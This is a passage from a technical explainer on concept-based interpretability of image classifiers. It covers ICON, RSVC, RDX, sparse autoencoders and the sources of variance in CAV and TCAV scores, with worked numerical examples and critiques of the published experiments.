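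5. **Add up the shares.** A concept's total is the sum of its shares over all the components. Whatever the concepts and the outcome don't explain is reported as a remainder, so the total is always 1.

This puts every layer of every model on the same scale, however many activations the layer has. Including the outcome matters because a good classifier's activations will vary with the correct class. If the outcome were left out, that variation could be attributed to any concept that often accompanies the class.

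### Ninety simulated models

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes. They created 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the images. The other 85 couldn't influence a model, but 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. They trained 90 models, covering six versions of the data, five network sizes and three random starts. They then varied each concept in the simulation to measure how much of each layer's variance it caused.

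Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

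Marginal R² is the share of variance that a concept explains on its own. Partial R² is how much less variance the full regression explains without the concept. Partial R² did slightly better than ICON at the output, where there is only one number to explain and ordinary regression works well. At the layer before the output, it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy with 250.

ICON's main advantage was that it assigned little importance to irrelevant concepts that were merely correlated with an important one. A linear probe scores a concept by how well a linear model can predict it from the layer's activations. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold under the linear probe, but at most 1.2-fold under ICON.

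The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the true answer is a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probes and CAVs measure other things, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. This advantage doesn't explain ICON's lead over marginal and partial R², which also measure variance. An error of 0.34 is still considerable, since about a third of the importance went to the wrong concepts.

### A lens artifact in skin photographs

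The clean skin-lesion network and the one trained with a microscope lens artifact came from a series of ten VGG-16 networks. For each network, Rane and colleagues pasted the artifact into a different share of the melanoma training images, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then examined all ten networks on the same test images.

ICON's share for the artifact at the output rose from about 0 in the clean network to 43% in the network trained with the most artifacts. These are shares of the explained variance only, and they don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the artifact. Each network was 0.2 to 7 points more accurate on test data with its own level of artifacts than on clean data.

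They also checked for false alarms by testing the clean network on images in which they varied how often melanomas had the artifact. This raised the correlation between artifact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the artifact stayed below 1% in the last two layers for all nine versions of the test set. The linear probe's share rose to as much as 12%, although the network hadn't changed. Scores based on CAVs stayed high and changed erratically.

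A similar test used a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training. The timestamp often appeared in the same test pictures as the microscope artifact, which the network under study did use. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the score from an ordinary CAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across versions of the test data.

These tests assume that an artifact absent from training has no influence on the last two layers. This assumption is reasonable but not certain. A lens border that covers part of a lesion could change the output of a network trained on images without lens borders, and a method that detected this effect would count as wrong.

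### Who gets the credit for shared variance

When two concepts usually appear together, the data often can't show which of them is responsible for the variation they share. ICON assigns the shared part by rule, giving it to the concept with the larger weight. In the first of two invented examples, a component depends only on the microscope artifact, with a weight of 0.8, and the timestamp has a correlation of 0.6 with the artifact. In the second, the component depends on both, with weights of 0.50 for the microscope and 0.45 for the timestamp, and their correlation is 0.9. The table shows the share of the component's variance that three rules assign to each concept.

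| Rule | Only microscope matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Microscope 0.64, timestamp 0 | Microscope 0.82, timestamp 0.04 |
| Partial R² | Microscope 0.41, timestamp 0 | Microscope 0.05, timestamp 0.04 |
| Shapley R² | Microscope 0.52, timestamp 0.12 | Microscope 0.43, timestamp 0.42 |

Shapley R² averages over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression, so it splits shared variance evenly. In the first example, it wrongly gives the timestamp some credit, while ICON gives the right answer. In the second, Shapley R² is the only rule that gives a sensible answer, and ICON is misleading.

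This is especially important when comparing models. If another model had the same two weights swapped, ICON would give 0.82 to the timestamp and 0.04 to the microscope. The two models would seem to rely on different shortcuts even though they are almost identical. A user can guard against this by checking the weights in **v** to see whether several concepts contribute to the same component.

The simulation doesn't test for this error, because the concepts that affected the images were independent of one another. All the correlated extra concepts were irrelevant, which suits ICON's rule.

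ICON can also understate how much a network relies on a concept when the concept is correlated with the outcome. If almost every melanoma picture in the probe dataset has the artifact, a network that relies on the artifact will have activations that vary with both, and ICON may assign most of the shared variance to melanoma, which could hide a shortcut. The experiment with ten networks doesn't rule this out, because the correlation between artifact and melanoma in those test images was only 0.30. A user who suspects a shortcut should therefore choose probe images in which the concept and the class don't usually appear together.

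### Variance is not an effect

ICON can describe only linear relationships, so if one model encodes a concept along a single direction and another encodes it in a more complicated way, the concept's share will be smaller in the second model even if both rely on it equally. The missing part goes into the unexplained remainder with the influence of any unlisted concept, and ICON can't separate the two. In the skin-lesion networks, the remainder was about 80% or more at every hidden layer that Rane and colleagues examined. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the network trained with artifacts in 40% of the melanoma images.

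A concept may cause a large share of the variance in a hidden layer even if the output barely depends on it. In the simulation, 13 of the concepts affected the images but had nothing to do with the correct answer. They caused 72% to 84% of the measured variance two layers before the output, depending on the version of the data, but only 1% or 2% at the output. The output is therefore the best place to compare models, and it also means the same thing in every model trained for the same task.

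Even at the output, the share depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept adds 2 points to a class score whenever it is present, and the score's variance from everything else is 1. The concept accounts for 50% of the variance if half the images show it, but only about 7% if 2% do, even though it adds the same 2 points to each of those images. A small share can therefore still mean a large effect on a few predictions, and ICON's shares for two models are comparable only if they are computed on the same probe images.

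Rane and colleagues recommend treating ICON's results as hypotheses and testing them separately, for example on images where the usual correlation is absent. Their own check on the ten skin-lesion networks has a weakness, because they tested each network on images with the same level of artifacts as its training data. Networks trained with more artifacts were therefore also tested with more, and the gap in accuracy would probably have grown even if all ten had relied on the lens equally. A fairer check would be to paste the lens into the same photographs for every network and record how much each network's predicted probability of melanoma changed.

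## Finding model differences that the chosen concepts miss

Two models can rely equally on each of the 50 concepts a developer chose, including "person", "water" and "net", and still differ on a concept the developer didn't list. A longer list makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because no list covers every visual property. ICON's unexplained remainder may include such a concept, but ICON can't identify it.

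A program can compare the models directly, without using the chosen concepts, and look for images that they represent differently. A person then tries to name what those images have in common and tests it like any other user-defined concept.

### Predicting one model's concepts from the other's activations

The obvious method is to extract concepts from each model and match them up. But if one extracted concept covers a dog's ears and snout together, while the other model's extraction yields ears and snout separately, the match will be poor even though both models encode both parts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, reduce this problem with a method called RSVC, which compares each concept from one model with all of the other model's activations at a layer. For a class such as "barbell", it works like this:

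1. **Extract concepts.** The program takes images that model 1 labels "barbell", cuts each into 16 patches and runs the patches through the model. It then factorises the activations as **A**₁ ≈ **U**₁**W**₁. Each row of **W**₁ is a concept vector, and **U**₁ records how strongly each concept appears in each patch. The experiments used ten concepts per class.
2. **Use the same patches for both models.** The program adds the images that model 2 labels "barbell", recalculates **U**₁ for the combined set, and records model 2's activations, **A**₂.
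3. **Predict the concept strengths.** A linear regression predicts **U**₁ from **A**₂. It has a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, so each prediction uses only a few of model 2's activations.
4. **Compare the predictions with the truth.** On new images, the program correlates the predicted strengths with the actual ones. A correlation near 1 means that model 2's activations contain the concept, while a correlation near 0 means that a linear model can't find it there.

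The program then swaps the models and repeats the procedure.

To help a person interpret a poor match, RSVC shows the patches where the concept is strongest and those where the prediction is much too high or much too low. One ResNet-50 concept for "barbell" was strongest for hands and arms lifting a barbell. The predictions from a small vision transformer, ViT-S, were too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S doesn't represent "hands lifting a barbell". But ViT-S might still encode the concept in a form that linear regression can't recover.

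They also tested RSVC on a known difference by training two networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square pasted in. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped identify them. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. Both networks were about 34% accurate, so accuracy didn't reveal the difference. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that couldn't be predicted from the second network's activations (the correlation was about zero). Two other eider concepts, for the bird's black-and-white pattern and for water, matched well between the networks. This shows that RSVC can find a large, simple difference without reporting differences for every concept.

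### Whether a poorly matched concept affects decisions

One model may contain a concept that the other lacks but barely use it. The replacement test checks for this by swapping the column of **U**₁ that holds the concept's actual strengths for strengths predicted from model 2. The program multiplies the result by **W**₁ to rebuild model 1's activations, then runs model 1's last layer on them. Even predictions from model 1's own activations aren't perfect, so the program repeats these steps with those predictions and compares the two outputs.

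Suppose a concept adds 2 points to the "barbell" score per unit of strength. If model 1's own activations predict a strength of 2.8 and model 2's predict 0.5, the concept contributes 5.6 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. If the concept added only 0.01 points per unit, the same mismatch would change the score by 0.023 points.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of models. The first three pairs classified ImageNet photographs. The last pair, DINO and MAE, had learned from unlabelled images in different ways before the researchers fine-tuned them to classify birds.

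| Models | Accuracy | A concept found in one model but poorly matched in the other |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 70.6%, 79.8% | Volleyball players with hands near the net (ResNet-50) |
| ResNet-50, ViT-S | 79.8%, 81.3% | Strawberries among other fruit (ViT-S) |
| ViT-S, ViT-L | 81.3%, 85.8% | Whales lying level at the surface (ViT-L) |
| DINO, MAE | 71.2%, 71.2% | A blue jay's tail (DINO) |

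Most concepts had a correlation above 0.6 with their predictions. In every pair except DINO and MAE, several concepts were important to one model but only weakly or moderately matched in the other. As the match got worse, the rebuilt activations changed more, but the class scores changed noticeably only when the concept was important. The predicted labels also depended on both match and importance. DINO and MAE had closely matched concepts, but small mismatches affected their outputs relatively strongly.

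The replacement test shows that model 1's decisions depend on information that the regression couldn't recover from model 2. It doesn't show that the missing concept makes model 2 less accurate, since model 2 may recognise barbells in another way.

Some mismatch also arises by chance. Two DINO models fine-tuned with different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and MAE. A poorly matched concept is therefore more interesting if it persists across seeds. Extracting more concepts also produced disproportionately many poor matches.

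Models can also differ greatly in accuracy with few additional mismatched concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues left 169 classes of waterbirds out of a network's training, then retrained only its last layer on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25% instead of 34%, but its number of poorly matched concepts was only slightly higher than that of a network that differed just in its random seed.

### Comparing which images each model groups together

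Extraction works badly when two models are very similar. In *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), the same researchers compared an early version (94% accurate) and a late version (98% accurate) of a network that recognises handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. Factorisation produced nearly identical sets of example images for both. Such examples are usually the images where a concept is strongest, and these tend to be easy cases, but the two versions differed on ambiguous digits.

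Their newer method, RDX, starts from the differences. It runs the same images through models A and B, and for each image it ranks all the others by distance in each model's activation space. Ranks make the models comparable even if their activations have different scales. If image j is the nearest neighbour of image i in model A, then D_A(i, j) = 1. RDX compares the ranks with

G(i, j) = tanh(γ × (D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)) / min(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)))

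A negative value means that the two images are closer in A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to differences between near neighbours, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The program then converts G into an affinity, F = exp(−βG), which is large for pairs that only A treats as similar. With γ = 0.1 and β = 5, values used in the experiments, three pairs of images would give these results:

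| Rank in A | Rank in B | G | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 101 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

The ranks differ by 100 in every row, but only the second pair has a high affinity. The images in the first pair are not similar under either model, so the change from rank 500 to 600 hardly matters.

Ranks depend on which image the ranking starts from, so the program averages the affinities for the two directions. Spectral clustering then groups the images so that affinities are high within each group. RDX discards the group with the lowest average affinity and shows nine images from each of the others. Swapping A and B reveals groups of images that only B treats as similar.

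For the digits, RDX found oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the early version placed close together and the late version kept apart. This plausibly explains the early version's extra errors.

### Removing one concept from a bird model

In a stricter test, Kondapaneni and colleagues used a bird model that scores every photograph on 112 human-defined concepts. They treated the 112 scores as the photograph's activation vector. They then made a second version of the model by deleting one score, "spotted wing", so the only difference between the two versions was known.

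RDX compared the two versions on 5,000 photographs. The groups found only in the full version showed mostly birds with spotted wings, while those found only in the reduced version mixed birds with spotted and unspotted wings. Factorisation produced groups such as yellow birds, seabirds and black birds, which were unrelated to spots and looked the same for both versions.

Another test shows that a concept's label can mislead. When Kondapaneni and colleagues deleted the concept "yellow back", the groups that RDX found included red birds as well as yellow ones. They suspect that the concept's score didn't distinguish bright yellow from bright red. Someone who relied on the label would have described the difference between the models too narrowly.

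The researchers also measured how often two images in a displayed group were closer together in the intended model than in the other. RDX did better than all the other methods on this measure, as expected, because it selects images by almost the same criterion. The example images are stronger evidence, although the researchers knew which concept they had removed when they interpreted the images. A harder test would ask people who didn't know which concept had been removed to name the difference.

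### Different groupings with similar accuracy

Kondapaneni and colleagues next compared DINO with its successor, DINOv2, on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. They first aligned the two models' activations as closely as possible with a linear map, so that RDX would mostly find differences that a linear map can't remove.

The groups found only in DINOv2 included tan gibbons, white-cheeked gibbons and spider monkeys. Those found only in DINO included siamangs on grass, various primates behind fences, and poor-quality pictures. DINO therefore seemed more sensitive to the setting and DINOv2 to the kind of animal, which should help DINOv2 classify the animals. But linear classifiers trained on the two models' activations were almost equally accurate, at 91.8% for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2. The gap was larger on mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, where accuracy was 93.3%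 for DINO and 96.5% for DINOv2.

The researchers caution that linking such differences to performance needs more work, and their comparison of CLIP with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs supports this. The fine-tuned version identified maples more accurately (79.6% versus 75.2%). RDX found that it grouped red maples and silver maples in autumn colours more tightly, but classifiers trained on either model did reasonably well on those pictures. In another group, mostly young silver maples near rocks and water, the fine-tuned version got eight of nine right and CLIP got four. Only some of the differences in grouping came with a difference in accuracy, and nine images are too few to show how large that difference is.

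Two models can even have similar activations but make different predictions. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. On ImageNet, training for more resistance made the models' activations more similar, but their predictions agreed less often. The researchers traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. RDX would miss such a difference because it examines only the activations that enter the final layer.

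In *Representational Difference Distillation*, Mugisha and Irakiza (2026) used the differences that RDX finds to train a small network to imitate a larger one, giving more weight to images that the two represented differently. The small network reached 75.58% accuracy, compared with 75.45% for an existing method. They trained each network only once and consider the gap too small to be meaningful, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting these differences improves accuracy.

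### Which properties recur across models

Another approach is to learn one list of concepts for several models at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) does this for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder, which converts the model's activations into strengths for 6,144 shared concepts. Most of these strengths are zero for any given input. Decoders then reconstruct the activations of all three models from the strengths. A concept that is useful for all three models should be active in all three.

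They measured how evenly each concept's activity is spread over the models:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M

Here pᵢ is model i's share of the times the concept was active, and M is the number of models. A concept that is equally common in all three models scores 1, one that is equally common in two and absent from the third scores 0.63, and one found in a single model scores 0. Over 1,000 concepts scored close to 1, and another cluster scored about 0.6. A few were active almost only in DINOv2, including lines converging towards a vanishing point and scenes viewed at an angle. These could be useful additions to a developer's list that contains only objects and colours.

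A concept that seems to belong to one model may still exist in the others, because the training is biased towards shared concepts and may represent other concepts poorly. Only 23% to 38% of the shared concepts, depending on the model, closely matched a concept from an autoencoder trained on that model alone. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias in a related method for language models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that learns separate sets of shared and model-specific concepts.

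The largest of these comparisons suggests that many differences between models will be hard to name. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated the similarity between its representations of every pair of photographs and factorised the results into 50 properties. They then scored each property from 0 to 1 by how well it matched a counterpart in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, so even the most widely shared properties varied considerably between models.

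For each of 1,059 properties, people looked at the 64 photographs that best represented it and judged what the photographs had in common. They found no clear pattern for 78% of the least shared properties, but for only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared properties, 80% involved a kind of object or another meaningful category, such as animals or food. The model-specific properties that people could interpret were more often visual, such as a colour or texture.

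The least shared properties were no less important for explaining which photographs a model represented as similar. A list of familiar concepts is therefore likely to cover the properties models share better than the ones that differ between them. But Mahner and colleagues didn't test whether the uninterpretable properties affect predictions, and a different factorisation might have made some of them interpretable.

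Architecture, amount of training data, model size and ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably predict how many widely shared properties a model had. A developer therefore can't assume that two models with similar designs and accuracy share their less common properties. The differences may also be harder to name in newer models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people found the features of general-purpose vision models less interpretable than those of older models of the same size trained on labelled images.

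### Testing a discovered difference on new images

RSVC and RDX display images because the models differ on them, so those images can't also serve as a fair test. Among thousands of images, some will form a group in one model and not in the other by chance, and people are good at finding a theme in any nine pictures. A developer can guard against this by separating the search from the test:

1. **Search on one set of images.** Run RSVC or RDX in both directions, and repeat the comparison with models trained from other random seeds where possible. Keep the differences that recur.
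2. **Name the concept.** Ask several people who don't know which model is which to describe the displayed images, then write down a definition and a prediction. For example: "Hiding the hands in a photograph of someone lifting a barbell will lower the barbell probability more in ResNet-50 than in ViT-S."
3. **Test the concept on new images.** Choose photographs with and without the concept by the written definition. Then test it like any other user-defined concept: check whether each model encodes it, and compare how both models respond to the same edits, including a control edit to the background.

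Two systems automate parts of this. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose differences between pictures from two image generators, then uses CLIP to check each proposed difference on a larger set of pictures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that edits one aspect of an image at a time and measures the change in a classifier's score. A developer could compare two classifiers by running the same edited images through both.

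In the barbell example, suppose hiding the hands lowers the probability by 0.30 in ResNet-50 and 0.05 in ViT-S, while the control edit lowers it by 0.02 in both. With enough photographs, this would be good evidence that ResNet-50 relies more on the hands. If hiding the hands lowers the probability by 0.05 in both models, they may still represent hands differently, but the difference has little effect on this class. If new photographs of hands lifting barbells don't activate the original ResNet-50 concept, its name was probably wrong, and the developer should look at the displayed images again before testing anything else.

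## What changes the answer when the model stays the same

Comparing two models makes sense only if repeating the test on one model would give about the same result. But two people can test the same network for the same concept and get different results because they used different random images, a different collection of photographs or a different layer. Averaging removes some of these differences. Others remain no matter how many images people collect, because the two tests measure different things.

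### Which random images come up

A CAV depends on which random images the program samples as the negative set. Wenkmann and Garreau studied the usual situation, in which the user has a fixed folder of concept images, often about 50, and can draw as many random images as they like. They proved that the CAV's variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images.

To check this, they varied N from 10 to 300 images and trained 50 CAVs at each value for stripes, zigzags and dots in a ResNet-50. They then fitted a/N + b to the variance, where b is the part that doesn't shrink as N grows. If b were zero, going from 10 to 300 would cut the variance 30-fold. In one layer, the fitted curves imply a cut of 21-fold for the difference of averages (the pattern-based CAV), 7-fold for logistic regression, and only 1.6-fold for a linear SVM, the default in the original TCAV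 software. The 1/N rule therefore describes averages well but not the SVM over this range.

Drawing more random images also can't make up for a small folder of concept images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets as random samples and derive the covariance of the pattern-based CAV:

covariance = Σ_c / n_c + Σ_n / n_n

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations, n is the number of images, and the subscripts stand for concept and negative images. If both kinds of image vary equally and the user has 50 of each, the CAV's variance is 2/50, or 0.04, times the variance of the activations. With 500 negative images, this factor falls to 0.022, and adding more can't bring it below 0.02.

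### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

An image's conceptual sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The TCAV score can behave differently because it counts how many images have positive sensitivity and ignores the size of each value.

Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity to stripes, 20 have a clearly negative sensitivity, and 20 are close to zero. Each run uses one CAV for all 100 photographs, so a slight shift in the CAV can flip the sign for many of the 20 borderline photographs together. If all 20 flip together, the score is 0.6 in some runs and 0.8 in others. A larger N makes the shifts smaller, but the sign can still flip for a photograph whose sensitivity settles at exactly zero.

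Wenkmann and Garreau use this to explain a plateau in their results. In the same ResNet-50 layer, with logistic regression, the standard deviation of the TCAV score on the fitted curve is about 0.07 for N = 10 and 0.04 for N = 300, and it barely falls after that. In one layer of a text classifier, the plateau was much higher, at about 0.15. A deviation of that size is enough to turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5.

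Averaging over several runs solves this problem, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. A standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.02 after 25 runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore give different advice for different purposes:

- Someone who needs a stable direction, for instance to remove a shortcut from a model, should use the difference of averages and put as many random images as they can afford into one run.
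- Someone who needs a stable TCAV score should divide the same images among many runs of modest size and average the scores. Doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long in their experiments.

They warn that the right numbers depend on the architecture, the layer and the software. Averaging the runs can't correct for an accidental feature of the concept images, because every run uses the same images.

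### A different collection of photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, uses two probe datasets to explain one network, a ResNet18 that labels scenes such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. The datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, both come from the Broden collection and have labels for objects and their parts.

For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets, they trained one CAV on each dataset. The CAVs detected their concepts well. On average, a random image with the concept scored higher than a random image without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

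Changing the dataset changed other kinds of explanation too. When Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's labels from the concepts in each image, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also used Network Dissection to label 123 of the network's units, and about half got very different labels from the two datasets. For example, one unit was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

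Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) adds that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A classifier for "bed" could therefore learn from sleeping animals in Pascal and from lamps and curtains in ADE20k.

Some of the difference probably also comes from the researchers' use of logistic regression to compute the CAVs. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel whatever noise is common in a particular dataset, as with brightness in the earlier stripes example. CAVs computed as a difference of averages might have changed less, but the researchers didn't test this.

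They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the model's training data. In the supplement, they measure this resemblance by retraining the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's own labels, then checking how often it succeeds. Accuracy was 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same source as its training data. A concept explanation learned from Pascal could hardly do better than 63.7%, since it has less information than the retrained layer.

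This advice has two limits. Few large collections have concept labels, so most users have little to choose from. A probe dataset that closely resembles the training data also shares its correlations. If every training image of a tench also shows an angler, and so does every probe image of one, the probe dataset can't separate the two. The best probe images probably match the training data in camera, lighting and framing but include combinations that the training data lacks.

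### What the concept is compared with

A pattern-based CAV is the difference between the average of the concept set and the average of the negative set. Replacing random photographs with plain fabrics as negatives therefore changes the CAV by the difference between the averages of those two negative sets. Larger samples make the estimate of this change more precise but don't remove the change. Schnoor and colleagues point out that researchers have largely overlooked the choice of negatives, although it is rather arbitrary. Someone could also manipulate an explanation by picking images that produce the result they want.

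Nicolson et al. encountered the problem with a melanoma classifier. When they used random images as negatives, the CAVs for clinical features were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite features were then often most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular blood-vessel patterns was most similar to the one for irregular patterns.

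The shared negative set is probably the cause, because both vectors start from the same average. Suppose the averages for regular, irregular and absent patterns are all equally far apart. The vectors from "absent" to the other two are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5 even though the two features are opposites. Much of each vector represents the presence of a visible pattern. Nicolson et al. concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores of clinical CAVs trained with either negative set. Training regular patterns directly against irregular ones would make more sense for a question about regularity.

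### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "the network labelled this a bathroom because it detected a shower" assumes that the network can detect showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easily a linear model could learn each concept from a ResNet18's activations, and compared this with how well the scene network recognised its classes. They measured both with average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scenes. For a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

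They then looked at the five concepts that another method ranked most important for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". The direction labelled "screen door" may therefore mostly represent bathrooms, which would make its apparent importance circular.

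Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because a network can combine several weak cues into a reliable decision. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while only a linear model was trained for each concept, sometimes on little more than ten positive examples. Still, a low score for a concept is a good reason to distrust its CAV, whatever the class's score.

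### High accuracy without the concept

A high score is less reassuring than it looks. In a test by Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, classifiers learned to recognise objects without any examples of them. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a ResNet-50's activations for 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
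3. Train a new classifier to separate these 50 mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both classifiers on new images, half of which show horses.

Over 148 kinds of object, the ordinary classifiers were 81% accurate and the ones trained on mistakes were 74% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the ones trained on mistakes achieved about three quarters of the ordinary classifiers' improvement over chance without any examples of the object. The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same setting.

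Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object. When they generated images to match the "car" vector, roads and vegetation appeared along with the cars. But the procedure itself creates some of the similarity, because the first classifier chose the examples for the second. The mistakes may also include cows, which share legs, fur and an outline with horses, so the second classifier may have learned from these features as well as from background such as grass. The experiment shows that accuracy can't confirm that a CAV represents the right concept, but it doesn't show how much of each CAV is background.

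They also trained CAVs with outlines of the object, so that the vector had to respond where the object was. These CAVs represented less water for "boat" and less grass for "horse", although for "car" they seemed to favour shiny metal. Outlines help separate a concept from its background, but they can't separate it from other properties of the same object.

### Concepts that usually appear together

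Nicolson et al. built a synthetic dataset called Elements to study correlated concepts. Each image contains several small shapes whose colour, texture, size and position the researchers control. They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In the third, red and triangle always appeared together, and the CAVs were almost identical.

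Correlation can also affect TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the version with all combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. Nicolson et al. think it is unlikely that the network used colour, because it didn't mislabel any of the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. It could still have done so, since every red shape in this version was a triangle and a network could use red as extra evidence without needing it. Recolouring the triangles would be a better test. More generally, as Rane and colleagues point out, a CAV-based score for one concept includes the influence of any others correlated with it.

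Real photographs have the same problem. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. Suppose a beard adds the vector **b** to the activations and a necktie adds **t**. If 60% of bearded people wear a tie and 10% of other people do, the pattern-based CAV for "beard" is **b** + 0.5**t**, which includes half the effect of a necktie. More data with the same correlation would not remove the necktie component.

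### Forcing the directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the CAVs for all the concepts together after the model's training. They minimise

L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV measures how well each vector fits its own concept. Each row of C is a CAV of length one, so CCᵀ is a table of the cosine similarities between concepts. I is the table that we would get if all the CAVs were perpendicular, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.8 add 2 × 0.8², or 1.28, to the penalty, and α sets how much the penalty counts.

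The CAVs became almost perpendicular, and on average they still recognised their concepts nearly as well as before. But recognition got worse for some concepts, including "young" in CelebA, where "pale skin" improved most. When α was very large, recognition fell sharply, because it is easy to find perpendicular directions that don't represent any concept.

Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit portraits with an image generator. Moving along the original "necktie" vector added a tie but also a moustache and glasses. The adjusted vector added the tie and changed the face much less.

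The researchers also planted a shortcut in a network that recognises blond hair. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. Half of the portraits with a timestamp also got a white box, as did 10% of those without a timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp vector from the activations improved accuracy slightly on portraits with timestamps but greatly reduced it on portraits without them. The adjusted vector gave good accuracy on both. This is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers knew what the vector should represent.

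The method can separate the timestamp from the box because many portraits have one without the other. If two concepts always appear together, the data determine only the sum of their vectors. Suppose beards and ties always appear together, and their vectors **b** and **t** add up to (2, 0). They could be (1, 1) and (1, −1), or (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), or any of infinitely many other perpendicular pairs with the same sum. The penalty is zero for all of these pairs, and recognition accuracy doesn't distinguish between them either, because no image has a beard without a tie.

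The only solution is to find or generate exceptions, such as bearded men without ties. A regression on both labels can then estimate **b** and **t** separately. This may still fail if the two concepts always appeared together in the model's own training data, because the model may have learned a single feature for both.

Making concept directions orthogonal can also introduce error. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, so a network may represent them in overlapping directions. If the true directions are 37 degrees apart, forcing them to 90 degrees moves each one about 27 degrees from its true direction.

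### Scores that change from layer to layer

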